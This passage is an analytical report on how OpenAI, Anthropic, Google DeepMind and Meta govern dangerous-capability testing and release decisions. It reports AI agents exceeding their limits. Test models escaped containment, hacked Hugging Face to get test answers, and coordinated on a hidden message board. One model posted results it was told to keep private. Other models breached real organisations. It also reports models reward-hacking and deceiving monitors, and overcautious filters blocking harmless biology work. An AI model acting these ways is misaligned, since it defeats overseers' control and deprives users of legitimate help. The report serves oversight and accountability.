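Getting access to rivals' models without safeguards would be a further difficulty, one xAI has already run into. xAI reported in the first version of its Grok 4.5 card that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.0 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because the model had refused every task. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4 per cent with its safeguards off. xAI later replaced the zero with 78.1 per cent, a figure from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards. A rival that tests only the public version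 can therefore mistake a capable model for a harmless one. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to give xAI a version that doesn't refuse.

Developers have good reason to hesitate before letting a rival test their models. The rival could use the answers to train its own model, a technique known as distillation, and xAI's frameworks describe security measures against this. A workable scheme would probably have the rival's staff run agreed tests on the developer's own computers, with a neutral body watching and publishing the results. It would also need a rule, set before testing starts, about which results delay a launch. Otherwise a developer could dismiss a competitor's bad review as biased and release the model on schedule.

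## OpenAI: from a Preparedness team to separate risk owners

OpenAI started with the kind of department that Musk dismissed. In 2023 it set up a Preparedness team to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject, which OpenAI denied. That same month OpenAI slowed the development of its next flagship model because of a worrying test result, which is some early evidence of how the company responds to such results under the newer arrangement.

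### The team and the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, gave its Preparedness team the technical work of researching, testing for, monitoring and forecasting catastrophic risks. The team also maintained the framework and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

The team had at least three heads in under three years. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had therefore begun to distribute it more than a year before the dispute. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to run the team.

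The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields in which a model might contribute to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two capability thresholds.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
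| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good engineering assistant | Fully automates AI research |

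A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release and sets a warning score for each test in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. For a model over a threshold, a second report describes how someone could still cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

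The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, originally sat on that committee, but Obsolete reports that he had left it by September 2024, when Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair.

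The Preparedness team therefore never had the authority to stop a release under either version of the framework. It could report a bad result and argue about what it meant, but Altman could release the model anyway unless the board intervened. Disbanding the team would change who assesses the risks, but Altman would still make the release decision, subject to the board.

OpenAI had already closed several other safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, and both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI, closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, closed in early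 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left that month.

### A test that broke into another company

Also in July 2026, OpenAI was running a cyber test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they hacked four other services. The AI agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board unknown to OpenAI's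 staff.

It is roughly as if the beginners in the crop-circle trial had left the sports field and broken into the surveyors' office to find the marking scheme, while the developer assumed they were still practising with the rope.

The incident shows a conflict between accurate testing and safe testing. OpenAI's framework requires accurate tests to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, but that version can do the most damage if it gets out. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests after the incident suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may well be true, but testers will still need models without those safeguards.

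OpenAI had also not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, and this apparently left room for the agents to organise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

An earlier unreleased model had caused a smaller problem. Transformer reports that it ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use, but did not tell the public until at least ten weeks later. No customer had access to the versions involved in either incident, so a careful release decision would not have prevented either one.

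OpenAI has since introduced a clear rule for who must act. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good rule because the teams pause when in doubt, and nobody has to persuade the others first. The monitoring is expensive, however, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

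### What the two sides dispute

OpenAI closed the Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and cyber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which summarised the Financial Times report. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reported that OpenAI made the change while preparing to sell shares to the public.

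OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web added the denial to its article, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

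In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different fields, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing who belongs to the team, whether it has its own staff and budget, and who combines its findings into one assessment. OpenAI named Jain but not the three leaders under her.

When judging the testing, who the risk owners report to matters more than the team's name. The Next Web described the new owners as working inside the teams that ship the product. If they report to Jain, as OpenAI says, their manager's job is safety, which is a stronger arrangement than xAI's, where the risk owners are unnamed. However, safety and research now share a vice-president, so a disagreement between Jain and the researchers presumably goes to someone responsible for both.

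The Next Web fairly described the case for dividing the work. A central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and its assessors may know less about a model than the engineers who built it. Putting a biologist or security expert among those engineers could improve tests and speed up fixes.

The drawback is that some risks don't fit into one field. The Hugging Face attack began as a cyber test, but it was also a failure to control a large group of agents. OpenAI's three leaders match the three fields in its framework. The framework separately lists other worrying abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards. Somebody at OpenAI may well be responsible for these, but the company didn't name anyone in its statement.

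### The Astra decisions

GPT-6 Astra gave the new arrangement a serious test almost immediately.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
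| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cyber and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| Early September | Began releasing Astra |
| Late September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents |
| 18 November | Confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version |

OpenAI acted quickly on the first result. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

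The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In work led by human experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

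The safeguards improved too. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack off-limits targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but the simulation used the hardest tasks from an evaluation that OpenAI already knew could go wrong, and the next incident may happen under different conditions.

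Under its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused some Astra work and continued the rest under tighter controls. That is defensible, because OpenAI had not yet ruled that Astra was Critical. But it announced the ruling and the adequacy of the safeguards on the same day, so the promise to halt never clearly applied. A less careful company could avoid ever halting by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready.

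OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the document, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was working on a framework for this, but does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework since.

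The late-September pause followed another incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent had gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. In a separate case, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the clearest example so far of a bad test result stopping the planned release of an OpenAI model, and it happened under the new arrangement.

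### What this can show about structure

These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI could still detect a dangerous ability and slow down after July, at least for cyber, even with the Preparedness team divided.

They are poor evidence that the new structure works better than, or even as well as, the old one. The advisory group, the framework and the chief executive's final say were all in place both before and after July. The same people, under different managers, may have done much of the testing of Astra, using tests the old team had designed. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, so outsiders can't credit it to Jain, the cyber leader, the advisory group or Altman.

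The Hugging Face attack probably affected the decisions more than the company's structure did. The attack had embarrassed the company, its causes were still under investigation, and a second escape would have been much harder to explain. OpenAI would have shown some caution that August under almost any structure. The old structure had failures too, since the agents had been using their message board for months while the Preparedness team existed.

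The Astra result was also unusually easy to interpret. The model scored 100 per cent and found new flaws in protected software, so it took little judgement to see that something had changed. A borderline biology result in a quiet month, with a launch date already fixed, would be a harder test. Astra's score on practical biological know-how was below OpenAI's warning line before the adjustment for refusals and above it afterwards. With a result like that, it matters a lot whether the person interpreting it can insist on more testing.

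*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes further changes. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. This is an improvement, because both of the summer's incidents happened before release. OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework sent every covered release to the group, so "may" leaves some doubt about how often the group sees decisions at earlier stages.

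InfoCom reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

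### Days or months of testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most powerful models to days. According to City AM's retelling, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI cited its automated tools and testing of near-final models. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

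OpenAI now releases models more often, so its framework calls for quick automated tests on every covered model and slower deep dives from time to time. A company can run far more automated questions in a week than it could in 2023, but automation saves much less time on expert conversations and transcript reading.

OpenAI also dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the new framework but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The 2025 framework mentions such training as a suitable test when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights. Giving priority to those models is reasonable, but without the extra training, test results for closed models are a less certain guide to their full ability.

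OpenAI does not appear to have published total testing times for its 2026 models. SecureBio had seven days with GPT-5.5, and ran one of its refusal tests on GPT-5.6 Sol only after the first customers had access. Astra's release began less than four weeks after the first Critical warning. In that time, OpenAI ran more evaluations, settled the rating, and strengthened and tested the safeguards. This was faster than the six months for GPT-4, even though Astra is far more dangerous.

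GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the pressure has eased somewhat. OpenAI can hold a model back for months when it thinks the result is bad enough, but it is less clear whether its testers can get two more weeks when they only suspect a problem.

### Criticism from inside

David Robinson, who led the drafting of the current framework and oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI. In an essay in The Atlantic, which the newsletter thezvi excerpted at length, he argued that the company's culture was a deeper problem than any particular rule. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues there had ever worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to adopt the slow planning and layers of redundancy common in those fields, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

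Robinson also objected to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and improves its safeguards as problems emerge. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the practice, writing that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry had learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage, formerly of AGI Readiness, replied that learning from experience was fine but that companies also used the term to excuse releasing products with known flaws. Brundage's argument is stronger, because a developer gains little by releasing a model to discover a weakness that its testers have already found.

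According to People Matters, OpenAI replied that it kept its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. The pauses support this. But the reply doesn't address Robinson's point about expertise, since a company can pause often and still lack people who know how to run a dangerous operation. OpenAI's September guidelines do propose "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, called Robinson's core criticism "substantial and correct".

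In October OpenAI also confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

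Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings may make other employees more cautious with outside testers, who rely on employees to learn what a model did and which safeguards were on. Clear written rules about what staff may share would reduce that problem.

The doubts had spread further by November. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. They worried that models were learning to cheat on the tests that reward them during training, and that the most advanced ones gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human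 monitors. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Two dozen unnamed people at two large companies may not be typical of their colleagues, but their technical worry matters for testing because an evaluator who reads a model's reasoning to check whether it is holding back needs that reasoning to be accurate. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might withhold models even at a cost, but warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports that warning, since the models that carried it out were running inside OpenAI in a test of how dangerous they were.

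## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each employ specialists to test for hazardous knowledge, and each has published a safety framework. They differ most in how clearly they identify who can stop a release. Meta identifies the decision-makers by two job titles. Anthropic has a chain of reviewers that ends with its chief executive. Google DeepMind has several councils, and outsiders can't tell which of them makes the final decision.

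### Anthropic's chain of review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* described how the company reviewed a capability assessment. A new team called Takeoff Intel evaluated the model, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised the work. The assessment then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, and finally to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who "decides whatever he wants", according to thezvi's summary.

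The second team is a good idea. Testers who have spent weeks on an evaluation tend to trust it, and a colleague whose job is to find its flaws can ask whether they tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability. But that colleague can only criticise, and the chief executive can still release the model, as at OpenAI.

In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He therefore had to judge the risks of models that his own research had helped create. Under the policy in force in 2025, he and Amodei ruled on thresholds together and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose most of its directors. The Trust could replace directors who tolerated a reckless release, but that would be slow when a launch is a week away. Anthropic's *Risk Report*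 (August 2026) has a section on changes to governance and review, so some of these rules may have changed.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the new version puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, alongside a system card for each new one. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the last Risk Report.

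Overall assessments make some sense when models get nearly full marks on many of the tests, but they make it harder for outsiders to catch a company breaking its own rules. A watchdog could catch xAI exceeding its limit on dishonesty because the limit was a published number.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Before version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise, and Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

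The argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful developer that pauses alone may achieve very little, because its rivals would continue and a less careful company would develop the same dangerous abilities a few months later. But every company near the front can make this argument at the same time, and then none has to pause until one is clearly ahead. A firm pledge also gives managers a reason to have safeguards ready on time, because a late safeguard would delay everything else.

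I find the argument for dropping it reasonable for research but weaker for releases, because a company can hold back one product without stopping its other work.

In April 2026, two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to R&D World. This is the clearest case of a capability result changing one of Anthropic's releases. Anthropic can evidently still hold a model back, but outsiders can no longer rely on a promise that it will.

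A government can also overrule a company's decision to release a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, within days of its release in June.

### Two thresholds for biology and chemistry

Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne summarises CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons.

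For the crop-circle developer, a CB-1 model would help three friends copy a famous design from a photograph. A CB-2 model would replace the only surveyor in the country who could invent a new design.

Anthropic applies CB-1 as a precaution, treating a model as having the ability and adding safeguards without having shown that a novice would succeed. It took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model reports many biology tests. Based on the results, the company could not rule out a worrying level of uplift, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. In one of the tests, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version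 of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The groups were tiny, but the Institute found no such trial at Google DeepMind or Meta.

The CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Since version 3.3, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds much harder to reach.

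The timing of the change also matters, because Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, might well have crossed the older threshold. The change appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

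Anthropic's more precise threshold is an improvement, because the old wording was vague and almost any good model gives an expert team some help. But a company that redefines a threshold shortly before a close decision about whether a model meets it should publish how the model would have done under both versions.

### The ruling on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026).

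The CB-1 decision was easy because Anthropic had already treated Opus 5.5's predecessor, Opus 5, the same way in July. For CB-2, Anthropic compared the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the whole set of tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The CB-2 decision therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's ruling on Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, which it held "with some uncertainty".

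Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with both automated tests and exercises run by people. Two of the automated tests were relevant to CB-2. One had the model design RNA sequences, and the other had it predict which variants of a virus's protein shell would package properly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence from outside the company and highlighted how much the decision depended on the exercises with people.

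In November, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quoted some results of these exercises for Opus 5.5 and a later model, Mythos 5.2, from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Participants worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders then estimated how long it would take to reproduce the submissions without the model. The estimates were 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

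The Mythos 5.2 participants had 16 hours, or two working days. If the Opus 5.5 participants had the same, they did about four days' work per day. That is a large gain in speed, but the low feasibility scores suggest much of the work was not very good. Anthropic's ruling makes sense if CB-2 means replacing a rare expert, but it would be harder to defend if CB-2 meant speeding up a team that already had some experts.

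These figures are also less reliable than they look, because there was no control group and graders had to estimate how a team would have managed without the model. Of the 32 people who worked with Mythos 5.2, 27 said the task would have been impossible in the time without it, but the Cambridge laboratory trial suggested that participants are poor judges of this.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like earlier models, made subtle errors of judgement throughout its work, such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant and mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. Opus 5 instead wasted effort checking itself and made its plans too elaborate, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. These weaknesses are obstacles for a team that can't recognise them, but a competent biologist who knows the literature could correct many of them, and better software around the model might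 fix others. A weakness is a safer reason for ruling out CB-2 if testers have tried hard to get round it.

thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. This is the right question. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled in about two months without changing the ruling. Comparing each model with the last allows risk creep, so somebody needs to go back now and then and compare the model with the threshold itself.

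Anthropic's summary of the ruling on Opus 5.5 uses "we" and names nobody. Based on the chain of review, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably signed off, but the summary doesn't show who did or whether any reviewers disagreed.

### One ruling, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic gave the same formal answer on several models in 2026 but did not protect them all in the same way.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Ruling on CB-2 | Biology safeguards |
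|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Not reached, "much less clear" | Expanded set on Fable 5 |
| Opus 5 | July | Not reached | Lighter set |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not reached, "some uncertainty" | Fable 5.1 as Fable 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not reached | As Fable 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Treated as CB-1 | As Opus 5 |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. The last row comes from Anthropic's public summaries of its test results.

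The thresholds alone therefore didn't determine the safeguards. Opus 5.5 got a stricter set than Opus 5, most likely because its results were close to those of Mythos 5.1. If so, test results changed the terms of its release even though it crossed no threshold. This is better than waiting for a model to cross one. But readers don't know which result moves a model from one set of safeguards to the other, and thezvi asked why Fable needed the stricter set if Opus 5 did not.

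In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent because its filters were stopping too much harmless work. The filters still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Biologists whose research is affected can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

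Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks that users give Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but from a model less able to do damage. For now, Anthropic has also set its cyber filters to block more than necessary while it works on reducing false alarms.

Much of the protection has to come from these outer layers. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without them, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. It did improve in long conversations about biological weapons.

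### What the outside testers checked

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself. It also gives outside evaluators different versions of its models, some without the training that makes them refuse. Anthropic says the evaluators' findings contribute to its decisions on risk and release.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of these evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) was not paid and had access to the model for ten business days. It used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR stated that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies.

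So METR's work, however good, can't confirm the CB-2 ruling, though a reader who sees "tested by METR" in an announcement could easily assume it does. MCNAIR reviewed a CB-2 ruling, but using only what Anthropic had published. The most useful outside check would give biologists access to the model and permission to publish their own view on whether it crossed the threshold.

### Tests that reached real companies

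Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that three Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Citing the incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card. Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

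Anthropic then added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests. In an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic rated every attempt as low severity. That is good progress, but some attempts still occur, so a test environment must be able to contain the model. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. A developer that hires outside testers should settle in advance who is responsible for containing the model, because the testers' computers may be less secure than the developer's.

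### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds below those levels, which gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches one. This is a good design as long as someone is required to act on the alerts.

The February 2025 version of the framework assigned the approval of response plans to bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. A plan could go to one or several of these bodies, and the framework didn't specify which would prevail if they disagreed.

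Google DeepMind has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models that only its own staff use. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the company's executives. The institute recommended appointing an executive risk officer and commissioning an independent audit, either of which would help. Testers need to know whom to tell about a bad result, even though a council brings more expertise to a decision than one person can.

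Google DeepMind has also published less, and sometimes later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks afterwards. Google described the first release as experimental, meaning users should expect faults, but they could still ask it about viruses, so the label is a poor reason to publish safety results late. The fuller report that followed lacked the expert scores that Reed and colleagues later had to add.

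The next generation of models brought little improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages Anthropic published on Opus 4.5. Google described several tests without giving the results, as Anthropic also did in places. Some biology results should stay private, but an independent body could still check them.

Google has let a biology result affect a release at least once. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and released the model with extra safeguards. Google does not appear to have published a case in which a bad result delayed or cancelled a launch. Business Today reported that Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Companies also restrict early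 access for commercial reasons, so this is weak evidence of caution.

### Meta's two reviewers

Meta is the most specific of the three about who decides. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, divides the work into three stages.

In the first stage, "anticipate", Meta identifies comparable models and holds workshops with experts on how the new model might contribute to a catastrophe. In the second, "evaluate and mitigate", it tests the model, typically before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level. In the third, "decide", research or product teams review the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and either executive can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

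Elsewhere in the framework, however, Meta writes that a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. If both passages apply, the Director can demand more work but can't approve a launch alone. If only the first applies, the Director could approve a launch alone. Meta should clarify who has the final say before the two officials disagree about a release.

The larger problem is that the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, who is best placed to object to a launch, and controls whether the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. Alexandr Wang, who became Chief AI Officer in 2025, also leads the division that builds Meta's models, so the person with the most to gain from a launch can approve it.

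Other people at Meta can object, but they have less influence. An internal governance group periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance. Meta is also developing a procedure that will let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously. Those reports will go to the governance group, the Director and the Chief AI Officer, so the Chief AI Officer would receive any complaint that he had approved a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

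Meta rates models as moderate, high or critical risk. A moderate-risk model could not contribute substantially to any of the threats in Meta's framework. A high-risk model could if it were released, so Meta will release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. A model is critical risk if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a threat, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and no safeguard would be enough.

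Meta's biological and chemical threats range from small groups with little skill obtaining known weapons to well-resourced experts developing new ones. These two extremes roughly match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. Meta gives no test scores for any level, and much depends on how the two executives interpret "substantially".

Meta has relaxed its rules for critical models. Its first framework, from February 2025, required the company to stop development. The new one, under the heading "Develop with Mitigations", allows work to continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels".

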